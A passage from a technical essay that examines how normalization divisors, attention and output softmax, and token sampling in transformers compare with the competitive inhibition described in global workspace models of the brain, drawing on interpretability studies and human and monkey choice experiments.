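Many current models also lack a fixed threshold of this kind. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that most modern models use gated units in their MLP layers, particularly SwiGLU. A SwiGLU unit takes two readings of the normalized stream, passes one through the smooth function $z/(1+e^{-z})$, and multiplies the result by the other. The formula they give has no added constant. If both readings are 2 and the divisor then doubles, each reading falls to 1 and the unit's output falls from 3.52 to 0.73, about a fifth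 of its earlier value. The unit amplifies the suppression but has no cut-off at which the feature drops out.

### How much one feature suppresses the rest

Suppose a feature holds 1% of the stream's squared length and doubles in strength. Its contribution goes from 1 to 4 parts in a hundred, so the total goes from 100 to 103. The divisor grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.03}$, or 1.015, and every other perpendicular feature falls by about 1.5%. For a feature with share $s$ that grows by a factor $k$, the others shrink to

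$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s\,(k^2-1)}}$$

of their previous normalized strength. The effect of doubling depends heavily on the share:

| Share of squared length before doubling | Change in its own normalized strength | Change in every other feature |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +100% | −0.15% |
| 1% | +97% | −1.5% |
| 25% | +51% | −24% |
| 90% | +4% | −48% |

A drop of 1.5% rarely takes a feature below a unit's threshold. In a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a second feature with a 1% share has a normalized strength of 6.4, which falls to 6.31. A unit would stop detecting it only if the unit's threshold lay between those two values. The first feature would have to become about 17 times as strong to halve the normalized strength of the others by itself.

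Features can weaken the others more when they grow together. If thirty features that each make up 1% of the stream's squared length all double, the rest fall by 27% after normalization. They look weaker because the stream has become longer and they didn't grow with it, not because any single feature suppressed its rivals. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) notes that a write parallel to the stream mainly lengthens it without turning it. A layer that strengthens every feature in proportion therefore suppresses none of them.

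### Outlier dimensions take over the divisor

These figures assume that the squared length is spread over many features, but in many models a few coordinates hold much of it. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical activation, concentrated at one token position and largely the same whatever the text. Qiu and colleagues found values above 1,000 in two dimensions at the first token of Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of Alibaba's open models. They also describe certain fixed dimensions that stay unusually large at most positions, a pattern they call residual sinks.

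Models vary widely in this respect. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured a maximum activation of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and one of the OLMo models. In models with very large activations in the middle layers, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers, while the other models needed hundreds. Variance across tokens isn't the same as a share of squared length, but the results suggest that a few directions can dominate the divisor.

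If an outlier makes up 90% of the squared length, a feature with 1% of the remainder has 0.1% of the total, and doubling that feature lowers the others by 0.15%, instead of 1.5% without the outlier. Ordinary features then hardly affect one another through the divisor. As the last row of the table shows, doubling the outlier lowers everything else by almost half but raises its own normalized strength by only 4%.

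Qiu and colleagues argue that trained models use outliers for this purpose. In one of their models, dimension 304 was persistently large. RMSNorm multiplies each dimension by a learned gain after the division, and the gain for dimension 304 fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1. If 4,095 coordinates have size 1 and one has size 64, the outlier raises the divisor from 1 to 1.41, which shrinks the ordinary coordinates by 29%, to 0.71. The division reduces the outlier to 45, and a gain of 0.004 then reduces it to 0.18, so it contributes almost nothing to the layer's input.

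This arrangement could reasonably be called inhibition, because it resembles the shared inhibitory neuron in the spiking models, which also suppresses all the candidates equally and represents none of them. But the competing neurons excite that inhibitory neuron, whereas Qiu and colleagues report that residual sinks aren't tied to specific inputs, which suggests that they don't carry content from the text. An outlier of nearly constant size always lowers every feature by nearly the same amount, so it doesn't favor any content over the rest.

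To find out whether models need the outliers, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens and capped the coordinates of the stream. With a cap of 100 or lower, training diverged. A cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Much of this harm came through the attention layers, where the outliers help some tokens receive most of the attention. When they gave these layers a learned gate that could scale their output directly, training converged even with a cap of 10, with a loss increase of 0.003.

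They then added gates after RMSNorm. Each gate computes a number between 0 and 1 from the normalized vector and multiplies one coordinate by it. The peak activation in the 2-billion-parameter model fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell slightly. A single gate for the whole vector reduced the outliers by a similar amount but left performance close to the baseline. The separate gates can suppress some coordinates more than others depending on the text, which a shared divisor can't do. Their advantage suggests that a model can use more than uniform rescaling here. But coordinates aren't features, and Qiu and colleagues leave open why the rescaling helps.

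### A 49% error from a 1% change in the divisor

Researchers have measured coupling through the divisor in GPT-2 Small. Each attention layer has several parallel heads, which add their outputs to the residual stream. To estimate how much a head contributes to a token's logit, interpretability researchers often project its output onto that token's row of the unembedding matrix and hold the divisor at its recorded value. To calculate the contribution exactly, they subtract the head's output from the final residual stream, normalize again and measure the change in the logit.

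Baroni and colleagues compared the two methods for all attention heads on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The estimates with a frozen divisor missed the true direct effect on the correct token's logit by 49% of its average size (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). In the version of the model without LayerNorm, the path from a head's output to the logits is linear, so the error was necessarily 0%.

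An error of 49% sounds like strong suppression, but a very small change in the divisor can produce it. Write $\ell$ for the token's logit, $d$ for the head's contribution with the divisor frozen, and $q$ for the old divisor divided by the new one. Ignoring constant terms, the true effect of the head is

$$\ell-q\,(\ell-d)=d-(q-1)(\ell-d).$$

For example, if the logit is 10, the frozen estimate is 0.3, and removing the head shrinks the divisor by 1%, then $q=1.01$ and the true effect is $0.3-0.01\times 9.7$, or 0.203. The frozen estimate is 48% too high. The error is large because the divisor rescales the whole logit, while the head supplied only a small part of it. Removing a perpendicular component with 2% of the squared length shrinks the divisor by 1%.

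The choice between tokens hardly changes. A 1% increase raises a logit of 10 to 10.1 and a rival token's logit of 8 to 8.08, so the gap widens from 2 to 2.02. The 49% error is therefore a serious problem for measuring a head's contribution, but it is weak evidence that the divisor determines which content prevails.

Earlier in the network, the divisor seems to matter less than other nonlinear steps. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing part of the stream with its value from another prompt. Researchers had suspected that LayerNorm was a main cause of the method's errors, but on 480 prompts it was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the method's limits probably come from other nonlinearities.

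*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) compares the roles of normalization and attention in Pythia-410M, an open research model. The study changed either the length or the direction of the model's internal vectors, by matched amounts. Restoring LayerNorm to its undisturbed state recovered 29.9% of the damage from changes in length and 13.7% of the damage from changes in direction. Restoring the outputs of the attention layers recovered 15.2% and 28.4%, respectively. Replacing one feature with another changes a vector's direction, so judging by these figures, its effects travel more through attention than through normalization.

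### What the divisor restores after an ablation

If features suppress one another through the divisor, removing one should release the others. Researchers found this release while studying self-repair. When they ablate a component, by deleting its output or replacing it with something unrelated, the model's prediction often worsens less than the component's own contribution would suggest. If an attention head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3.

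Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, expected later attention heads and MLP layers to account for nearly all of this. They found that the final normalization accounts for part of it. With $S$ and $S'$ for the divisor before and after the ablation, and no other component responding, the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\ell=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta d,$$

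where $\Delta d$ is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, so the divisor has made up 0.19.

Removing a head that strongly supports the correct token usually shrinks the divisor, because such a head tends to write in the same direction as other components, so the residual stream vector is shorter without it. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The divisor shrank for 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and for all of them when they set the output to zero. In the model's last layer, no other component could respond to the ablation, yet zeroing a helpful head there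 sometimes raised the correct token's logit.

Averaged over many layers and several models, the changed divisor made up around 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda also describe this figure as a share of the self-repair, which would be a different quantity, since later components account for the rest of the self-repair. They capped each token's percentage between 0 and 100 because the raw ratios could be extreme, and they recommend reading the result as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a precise measure of its size. The figure covers only the tokens on which each head contributed most.

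Two studies from 2026 find that the divisor plays a smaller part. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a familiar task in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads do much of the name copying, yet removing all three reduces the margin between the two names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight backup heads make up most of the loss by roughly tripling their own contribution.

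When Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation with every normalization divisor fixed at its value from the intact model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The changed divisor had therefore slightly boosted heads throughout the model, but most of the recovery specific to the missing name came from particular heads that responded to its absence.

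Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied true-or-false judgements in larger models. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the difference between the two verdicts. The researchers gradually moved these neurons' activity from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse, and then continued past that value. Other neurons, which had opposed the correct verdict, began to support it. In the three models where the researchers measured the final divisor, its change could explain at most 4.5% of this shift for the neurons they examined, and in half the cases it would have had the opposite effect.

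Changing the divisor also can't turn a negative effect into a positive one, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. One neuron in Qwen2.5-7B went from lowering the correct verdict's margin by 2.86 to raising it by 4.08, so some later computation must have produced the reversal.

The figures of 30% and 4.5% don't contradict each other. Ahmad and colleagues replaced a signal with its opposite instead of deleting it. If a component's activity changes by $\Delta a$ along its direction $f$, the squared length of the stream becomes

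$$\lVert x+\Delta a\,f\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+2\,\Delta a\,(x\cdot f)+\Delta a^2\lVert f\rVert^2.$$

Removing something aligned with the stream makes the middle term negative, so the stream shrinks. Pushing further in the opposite direction makes the last term grow until it outweighs the middle one, and the stream gets longer. Ahmad and colleagues state that their bound doesn't apply to deletion, where the divisor has a real effect that experimenters have to control for.

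The choice of measure probably contributes too. Rushing and Nanda tracked the logit of a single token, while Ahmad and colleagues tracked the difference between two sets of logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1.02 adds 0.2 to a logit of 10 but only 0.04 to a difference of 2. The difference is more relevant to which content prevails.

### The copy and the stored stream

In a pre-norm transformer, this suppression affects only the copy that a layer reads. In the first example, A has a strength of 1.2 in the copy and fails the threshold, but it remains at 3 in the stream. If a layer then writes $-4$ along B, the next layer receives A at 2.0, and A passes without any layer having rebuilt it.

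Post-norm, by contrast, normalizes the stored stream itself. In a four-dimensional example, the stream starts with A alone at strength 2, and three successive layers write new perpendicular features B, C and D, each at strength 2.

| After the layer writes | Stored stream, pre-norm | Stored stream, post-norm |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 0, 0) |
| B | (2, 2, 0, 0) | (1.41, 1.41, 0, 0) |
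| C | (2, 2, 2, 0) | (1, 1, 1.41, 0) |
| D | (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.71, 0.71, 1, 1.41) |

Under pre-norm, the next layer receives all four features at strength 1. Under post-norm, each new feature halves the older ones' share of the squared length, so A ends with an eighth of it and D with half. This fading is closer to displacement from a limited store, but it favours whatever came last, regardless of which older content matters more. It is also reversible in principle, because the next normalization would bring A back to 2 if later layers cancelled B, C and D exactly.

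Pre-norm has the opposite bias, because the stored stream keeps getting longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) models each layer's output as an independent random vector of length 1. After $L$ layers the squared length is $L$ on average, so a new layer needs an output of length about $\sqrt L$ to have a chance of overwriting the stream. After 64 such outputs, adding another shrinks the earlier ones by only about 0.8% after normalization, and it would need a length of almost 14 to halve them.

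Real models partly make up for this. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured rapid growth of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B and points out that later layers can learn larger weights to compensate. Where they do, their outputs suppress earlier content in the normalized copy more than the simple model predicts, but that content keeps its strength in the stream itself.

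The last normalization is an exception because no layer follows it at that token position. A feature that is weak in the normalized copy has no further chance to influence the next token.

### Erasure by writing the negative

A layer can also suppress a feature by writing its negative into the stream. With A at 3 and B at 4, an output of $-3$ along A leaves $(0,4,0,0)$ in the stored stream, and every later layer reads zero for A until something writes it again. B rises from 1.6 to 2.0 in the normalized copy. An output of $-2.1$ would instead leave A at 0.9, or 0.44 after RMSNorm. Unlike the shared divisor, this operation changes the ratio between the two features, and it can remove one without changing the other's stored strength.

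*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* looks for such writing by measuring the angle between a layer's output and the stream. If features are perpendicular, a right angle means that the layer adds something new, a smaller angle means that it strengthens what is already there, and a larger angle means that it erases some of it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found a specific case, in which late MLP layers lower the score of the token that is currently most likely.

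Rushing and Nanda traced this erasure to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron, responding to it, adds $-0.7x$, for a net effect of $0.3x$. If an experimenter removes the early component, the logit falls by only $0.3x$. The neuron seems to have repaired the other $0.7x$, but it has only stopped erasing. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the single most effective neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of cases. The neurons responsible vary with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most effective on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

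Ahmad and colleagues show that this opposition is already present before anyone intervenes. They selected neurons and similar units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", and measured how each unit's contribution to the verdict changed with the strength of the core signal. Within the range that occurs naturally, the relation was close to a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=E_0+\gamma\lambda.$$

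Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons are at their normal value and $-1$ when they have the value for the opposite verdict. A negative slope $\gamma$ means the unit opposes the core signal more as the signal gets stronger. Of 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9% of each unit's range. The proportion of opposing units depends on how the researchers chose the units, so it may not hold for the whole model.

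Negative writing is selective and changes what the model stores, so it is closer than normalization to the inhibition in a winner-take-all circuit. But the units in these studies mostly oppose the signal that drives them. This limits a strong signal, much as an inhibitory partner cell reduces the amplification in Rawat and colleagues' circuit. A transformer could learn the mutual inhibition of a winner-take-all circuit between features A and B with one neuron that reads A and writes the negative of B, and another that reads B and writes the negative of A. The straight lines are also evidence against a sudden switch from one side to the other in the units that Ahmad and colleagues measured, because the units' opposition weakens in proportion to the core signal.

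## Does the output softmax select one content for the rest of the model?

The softmax turns the logits into a probability for each token, a separate step draws one token, and another feeds that token back into the model. A model could do any of these without the others, so they are not a single act of selection by the softmax.

### Grading, sampling and re-entry

The softmax gives every token a probability above zero. In the earlier example, the three tokens, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, got probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

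Sampling selects a single token. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1, then takes the first token if the number is below 0.67, the second if it is between 0.67 and 0.91, and the third otherwise. Only the selected token is added to the text, even when two tokens each have a probability of 0.5.

The random draw follows its inputs less reliably than a winner-take-all circuit that starts from rest, since a third of the draws in this example pick a token other than the most likely one. Whoever runs the model can remove the randomness by always taking the most likely token. The softmax is then unnecessary, because the token with the highest probability also has the highest logit. The exclusion of all other tokens therefore comes from the program's selection rule, which is outside the network.

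Feeding the chosen token back into the model makes the result available to the lower layers, because the next position starts from that token's embedding. In a standard transformer, this is the only path from the top of the model to the bottom. Attention carries information to later positions, but block 10 can read only what blocks 1 to 9 wrote at earlier positions. A result that first appears in block 40 can reach block 41 at the next position, but it can't reach block 10 unless it affects which token the program draws. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the blocks can perform must therefore pass through at least one token.

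The model often computes probabilities for the next token without any token being selected from them. While it reads a prompt, it can compute a distribution at every position, but the prompt already contains the next token, so the program doesn't use the distribution. In ordinary training on text, the next position receives the token from the training text, even if the model gave it a low probability. The probabilities affect the training gradient, but no token selected from them is fed back as input. In reinforcement learning, selected tokens do become input, because the model trains on text it has generated itself.

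### What the draw discards

The next embedding identifies only the chosen token. If the program draws "Paris", the embedding is the same whether its probability was 0.99 or 0.3, and it does not indicate which token was the runner-up. In GPT-2 Small, the program uses a final vector of 768 numbers to choose one token out of 50,257, which conveys at most 15.6 bits of information.

However, sampling a token from a transformer doesn't change the activations that produced the scores, whereas a winner-take-all circuit silences the losing units. Attention layers at later positions can still read the vectors that gave a rejected token its score. For example, if the model almost chose "a" over "Paris", the evidence for "a" that the middle layers assembled is still there when the model processes the next token.

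The last block is an exception because its output goes only to the final normalization and the unembedding matrix, not to a later attention layer. Anything that first appears in the last block can affect the next token's probabilities but has no other effect on the model.

The Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* keeps the text fixed when it measures an effect on a later position, so the effect must travel through attention rather than through the sampled token.

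One of the study's examples shows content that persists without ever being sampled as an output token. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply. The model output only the count, but the lens also showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the predicted next token.

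Such unspoken content can also affect behaviour. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without the interruption, even though the training had not directly targeted that behaviour. Concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" had become active in its J-space, and ablating them largely reversed the improvement. The lens tracks concepts that the model is disposed to put into words, which need not be the tokens that were most likely after the one sampled at a particular step. But the results show that a content can influence a model without being selected by the output softmax.

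### How the final normalization changes the odds

In the softmax, changing one token's logit leaves the odds between any two other tokens unchanged. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the standard model, as *Choice Set Effects* (Dean, 2022) describes it, people given an additional option either choose it or make the same choice among the old options as before.

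The independence holds only if the two logits themselves stay the same. In a transformer they depend on the length of the final vector. With $w_i$ for token $i$'s row of the unembedding matrix, and setting aside the learned gain and bias, RMSNorm gives

$$z_i=\frac{w_i\cdot x}{r(x)},$$

where $r(x)$ is the root mean square of the final stream $x$. Now add a vector $v$ that is perpendicular to $x$ and to every row of the matrix. The numerator doesn't change because the unembedding ignores $v$. The divisor grows, so every logit shrinks by the same factor.

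Suppose two tokens have logits of 4 and 2. The first then has 88% of their combined probability. If the added vector doubles the length of the stream, the logits fall to 2 and 1, and the first token's share falls to 73%.

| Squared length of $v$, relative to the rest of the stream | Factor by which the stream gets longer | Logits | First token's share of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 2 | 0.88 |
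| 0.1 | 1.05 | 3.81, 1.91 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2 | 2, 1 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 4 | 1, 0.5 | 0.62 |

Doubling the length has the same effect as doubling the temperature, but whoever runs the model sets the temperature, while the model's activity determines the length. The share approaches one half but never drops below it, so the first token remains the most likely. A program that always takes the most likely token would therefore produce the same text in all four rows. With sampling, the second token would be picked in 27% of the draws that go to either of the two, up from 12%.

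The added activity can also represent a competing token. If it points along a third token's row, perpendicular to the first two tokens' rows, it raises the third token's logit and also lengthens the stream. The odds between the first two tokens then become more even, as they do when $v$ represents nothing. The second row of the table suggests that this side effect is usually small, since even adding activity with a tenth of the stream's squared length lowers the share by only one point.

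### Neurons that write where the unembedding doesn't read

Some models have neurons that affect the output mainly by changing the divisor in the final normalization. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) examined these neurons in the last MLP layer, whose output goes straight to that normalization. They named them entropy neurons because entropy is the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

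Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons because their output weights are large but barely favour any token over another, which seemed incompatible. Stolfo and colleagues measured how unevenly a neuron affects the tokens by projecting its output weights onto every token's row, correcting for length, and taking the variance. A neuron that adds the same amount to every logit has a variance of zero and no effect on the softmax. Training usually includes a penalty on large weights, so weights that do nothing useful should shrink. Stolfo and colleagues therefore inferred that these neurons must matter in some other way.

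They looked for an explanation in the unembedding matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of breaking a matrix into perpendicular directions, shows how strongly each direction in the stream affects the matrix's output. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions have almost no effect, which is surprising because a model that has to distinguish more than 50,000 tokens might be expected to use every direction it has. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dozen directions.

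Stolfo and colleagues tested whether the neurons work through the divisor. They fixed each neuron's activity at its average value and measured how much the model's loss changed on 25,600 tokens of web text, then repeated this with the final divisor held at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons they selected, holding the divisor fixed removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it.

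The researchers found such neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 7B uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean as LayerNorm does, so the mechanism doesn't depend on that step. In LLaMA2 7B, fixing each of these neurons at its average activation changed the entropy of the output but rarely changed which token was most likely.

### A hedge against confident mistakes

One neuron in GPT-2 Small shows the benefit of this. It slightly raises the loss on correct predictions but prevents very high losses on confident, wrong ones. In one passage, the model wrongly gave "otherapy" a high probability after "Mes", and the neuron activated and reduced the loss.

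The neuron also responds to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the second half, the model could copy from the first, so its loss and entropy fell sharply. When they kept the neuron's activity from rising above its first-half average, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been limiting the model's certainty.

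They then traced part of the cause to induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote whatever followed it. When they disabled one such head by forcing it to attend only to the first token of the sequence, the neuron's activity fell considerably. Disabling two more brought it close to its level before the repetition began. In this case, the repetition the model detected changed the divisor, which changed the probabilities of all the tokens.

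Confidence neurons are therefore good evidence that the final division can do more than keep training stable. The neurons use it to scale down every logit by the same factor, which changes how much probability the model gives its most likely token without changing which token that is. Because they are in the last MLP layer, later positions have no access to their activity.

A model can also regulate confidence without using the divisor. Stolfo and colleagues describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. This moves the output towards or away from the token frequencies in the training text, which are a sensible guess when the context offers little help. Because these neurons affect common and rare tokens differently, they can change the order of two tokens, which dividing every logit by the same number can't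 do.

### Confidence neurons without LayerNorm

If confidence neurons work through the divisor, they should stop working when the divisor no longer changes. Baroni and colleagues tested this in their GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. In GPT-2 Medium, they identified the same three top confidence neurons before and after removing LayerNorm. The neurons still had large weights and wrote mainly to directions that the unembedding ignores. Fixing any of the three at its average changed the loss in the original model but not in the model without LayerNorm.

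That model was also more confident. Its average entropy on the test text was 2.53, equivalent to an even choice among about 13 tokens, compared with 2.86, or about 17 tokens, for the original GPT-2 Medium. The extra confidence was not justified, since the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034.

The loss of the confidence neurons probably explains only part of this. Ablating all three in the original model lowered entropy by a little over 3%, while removing LayerNorm lowered it by almost 12%. Retraining also contributed, because the neurons had less effect even in the retrained control model, which kept LayerNorm. When Baroni and colleagues ablated the top three neurons in the small control model, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the losses still differed by about 0.06. They suggest that attention and MLP layers may also regulate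 confidence less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

The increase in confidence was much smaller in the largest model. GPT-2 XL had an entropy of 2.396 originally, 2.381 without LayerNorm and 2.358 in the control, so removing LayerNorm left it slightly less confident than the control. Ablating GPT-2 XL's top three confidence neurons also shifted its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The experiments confirm that these neurons depend on a changing divisor, but the drop from 2.86 to 2.53 isn't a reliable measure of how much a model relies on them.

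### Third options in human and monkey choices

Decision-making researchers have looked for a similar effect of normalization in animals and people. *How does value distract?* (Summerfield and Dumbalska, 2020) illustrates the general phenomenon with a restaurant customer who switches from white wine to red when the waiter also offers rosé, even though the customer never considers it.

According to the normalization account, the brain's signal for an option is proportional to its value divided by the total value on offer:

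$$R_A\propto\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B+v_C}.$$

The value of C affects the difference between the signals for A and B, but not their ratio. If neural noise stays the same size, a smaller difference makes errors more likely. For example, if A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and C is worth 2, the signals for A and B are 0.50 and 0.40. If C is worth 7 instead, they are 0.40 and 0.32. If the noise on the difference is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal for A is larger than the signal for B in 84% of comparisons in the first case and 79% in the second.

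A language model that samples its next token works in much the same way. Adding random Gumbel noise to each logit and then picking the token with the highest result selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. At a fixed temperature, the noise has a fixed size, so when the final normalization shrinks the logits, the weaker token wins more often.

Louie, Khaw and Glimcher (2013), in *Normalization is a general neural mechanism for context-dependent decision making*, found that the choices of monkeys and people depended on context in a way consistent with this account. As a third option became more valuable, the better of the other two lost some of its advantage.

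The human result did not replicate in a preregistered 2020 study by Gluth's group, described by Summerfield and Dumbalska, which used the original study's code and more than 100 participants. The third option's value had no effect on how accurately people chose between the other two, but it did slow their responses. The original study had found an effect on choices but not on response times. Gluth's group also identified a weakness in one of the original analyses that may have made a positive finding more likely.

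Eye movements suggested that a valuable third option might interfere by holding people's attention, without any division of neural signals. People at first looked at valuable and less valuable third options to a similar degree, but they lost interest in the less valuable ones sooner. Attention would not explain the results in monkeys, which responded about ten times as fast as the people and were even more susceptible to the effect. The replication didn't challenge those results.

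Webb, Glimcher and Louie (2020), in *Divisive normalization does influence decisions with multiple alternatives*, defended the normalization account against the failed replication. Two of them had worked on the 2013 study, so neither side of this exchange is independent of the original dispute.

Researchers also disagree about whether a valuable third option makes choices worse or better. *Value-based attentional capture affects multi-alternative decision making* (Gluth, Spektor and Rieskamp, 2018) reported four experiments with 147 people. It could not reproduce an earlier finding that such an option improves choices, and concluded that the option captures attention and makes choices worse. *Consistent patterns of distractor effects during decision making* reanalysed the 2018 data and found both effects, each dominant for different combinations of values. Data from two other sites showed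 the same pattern. A later brain-stimulation study, *Intraparietal stimulation disrupts negative distractor effects in human multi-alternative decision-making*, still describes little consensus on the direction of the effect.

In principle, a transformer's final normalization can make the odds between two tokens either more or less even. Activity perpendicular to the residual stream lengthens the stream and makes the odds more even. Activity that partly cancels the stream can shorten it, which sharpens the preference between the two tokens if the cancelled part didn't contribute to either logit. So even a confirmed improvement in human choices wouldn't by itself rule out a shared divisor.

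There is also some doubt about whether the brain normalizes value by division. *The functional form of value normalization in human reinforcement learning* concludes that division poorly explains how people represent the values they learn through reward. It calls the evidence for division in the brain's main valuation areas scant, but leaves open that perceptual and attentional areas, such as the parietal cortex, may use it.

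The comparison with human choice is therefore weaker support for the equivalence than it seems. In a language model, the effect follows from the order of operations, and researchers have found neurons that use it. The monkeys' choices fit the same equation, but it is unclear whether division causes third-option effects in people.

### Re-entry without a draw

Feeding a result back to the lower layers doesn't require a single winner. Instead of drawing a token, a program could give the next position a weighted average of the token embeddings,

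$$\bar e=\sum_i p_i\,e_i,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. It could also skip the vocabulary and pass on the model's final hidden vector. Either method would let the lower layers use what the upper layers had computed without excluding any rival.

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12 and, for simplicity, embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The mixture is $(0.88,0.12)$, which RMSNorm turns into $(1.40,0.19)$. If the program had drawn the first token, the first layer would have received $(1.41,0)$. The first token's component is nearly the same in both cases, but the mixture also keeps a component for the second token.

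A hard choice has an advantage when several tokens belong together. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. Once the program has drawn "New", the next token is almost certainly "York". If it instead feeds back an even mixture of "New" and "Los", the next distribution may be split between "York" and "Angeles". Choosing both words independently from those two distributions would then produce a mismatch, such as "New Angeles", half the time. The draw prevents this because every later position depends on the same choice. A hidden vector could in principle preserve the pairing, since it can contain more than separate token probabilities, but the model would have to learn to use it that way.

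*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that a model with its J-space suppressed can still speak fluently and make many automatic inferences, but struggles with more complex internal reasoning. At least part of that reasoning therefore depends on contents inside the network that have not passed through the output softmax. This result doesn't show whether a model can reason through a long chain of steps without sampling, because the models in the study still generated text one token at a time.

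## Is the inhibition global in the sense a workspace needs?

In global workspace theory, a content that enters the workspace keeps out competing contents, wherever in the brain they arose. Each shared divisor in a transformer covers only certain contents and has a limited effect on them, so the comparison depends on both its reach and its strength. Two computer models by neuroscientists show what the theory requires.

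### Inhibition in the workspace simulations

Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) simulated the Stroop task in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*. In this task, a person sees a colour word printed in another colour, such as "green" in red ink, and has to name the ink. Reading is so well practised that the word tends to interfere. The model separates specialized processors, which handle features such as the word and the ink colour, from workspace neurons with long-range connections. The workspace neurons send back signals that strengthen some processors and suppress others, so the ink colour can determine the answer. Only one pattern of workspace activity can dominate at a time, although several representations can coexist in the processors.

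*A neuronal network model linking subjective reports and objective physiological data during conscious perception* (Dehaene, Sergent and Changeux, 2003) simulates the attentional blink, in which people often miss the second of two targets if it appears within about half a second of the first. In the model, excitation travels up through a series of areas and back down. The cells for the two targets inhibit each other only in the higher areas, through inhibitory interneurons, so the model can begin to process both targets in the lower areas.

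Once the first target's activity reaches the higher areas, they send excitation back to the lower ones, which keep driving the higher areas. This loop sustains the first target's activity after the picture has gone, and its inhibition keeps the second target's activity from reaching the higher areas. The second target still causes a brief response in the lower areas, but it fades without excitation from the higher ones.

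*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) describes the workspace neurons as pyramidal cells with long axons, densest in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex. Pyramidal cells are excitatory, so a group of them can suppress a distant competing group only by exciting inhibitory cells near it. According to the commentary, the workspace can attend to only one representation at a time. This would explain why people absorbed in a task can miss a person in a gorilla suit, and why attending to one process can delay the perception of another by hundreds of milliseconds.

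These models suggest four requirements. All candidates for the workspace must share the inhibition, even if they come from unrelated processors. The losing candidates must stop having influence outside their own processors. The winner must strengthen and sustain itself through feedback, and its content must become available to many processes at once.

Meeting the first requirement with separate connections takes $n(n-1)$ neurons for $n$ contents, if each content needs its own neuron to suppress each of the others. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 MLP neurons, enough for 192 contents even if those neurons did nothing else. A shared divisor lets every content suppress every other through a single sum, which is the best reason to look for a workspace's inhibition in normalization.

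### The reach of each operation

| Requirement | Workspace simulations | LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Attention softmax | Output softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pool for all candidates | Yes, in the higher areas | All features, but at one token position and one layer | Earlier positions and the current one, separately for each head | The whole vocabulary, after the last layer |
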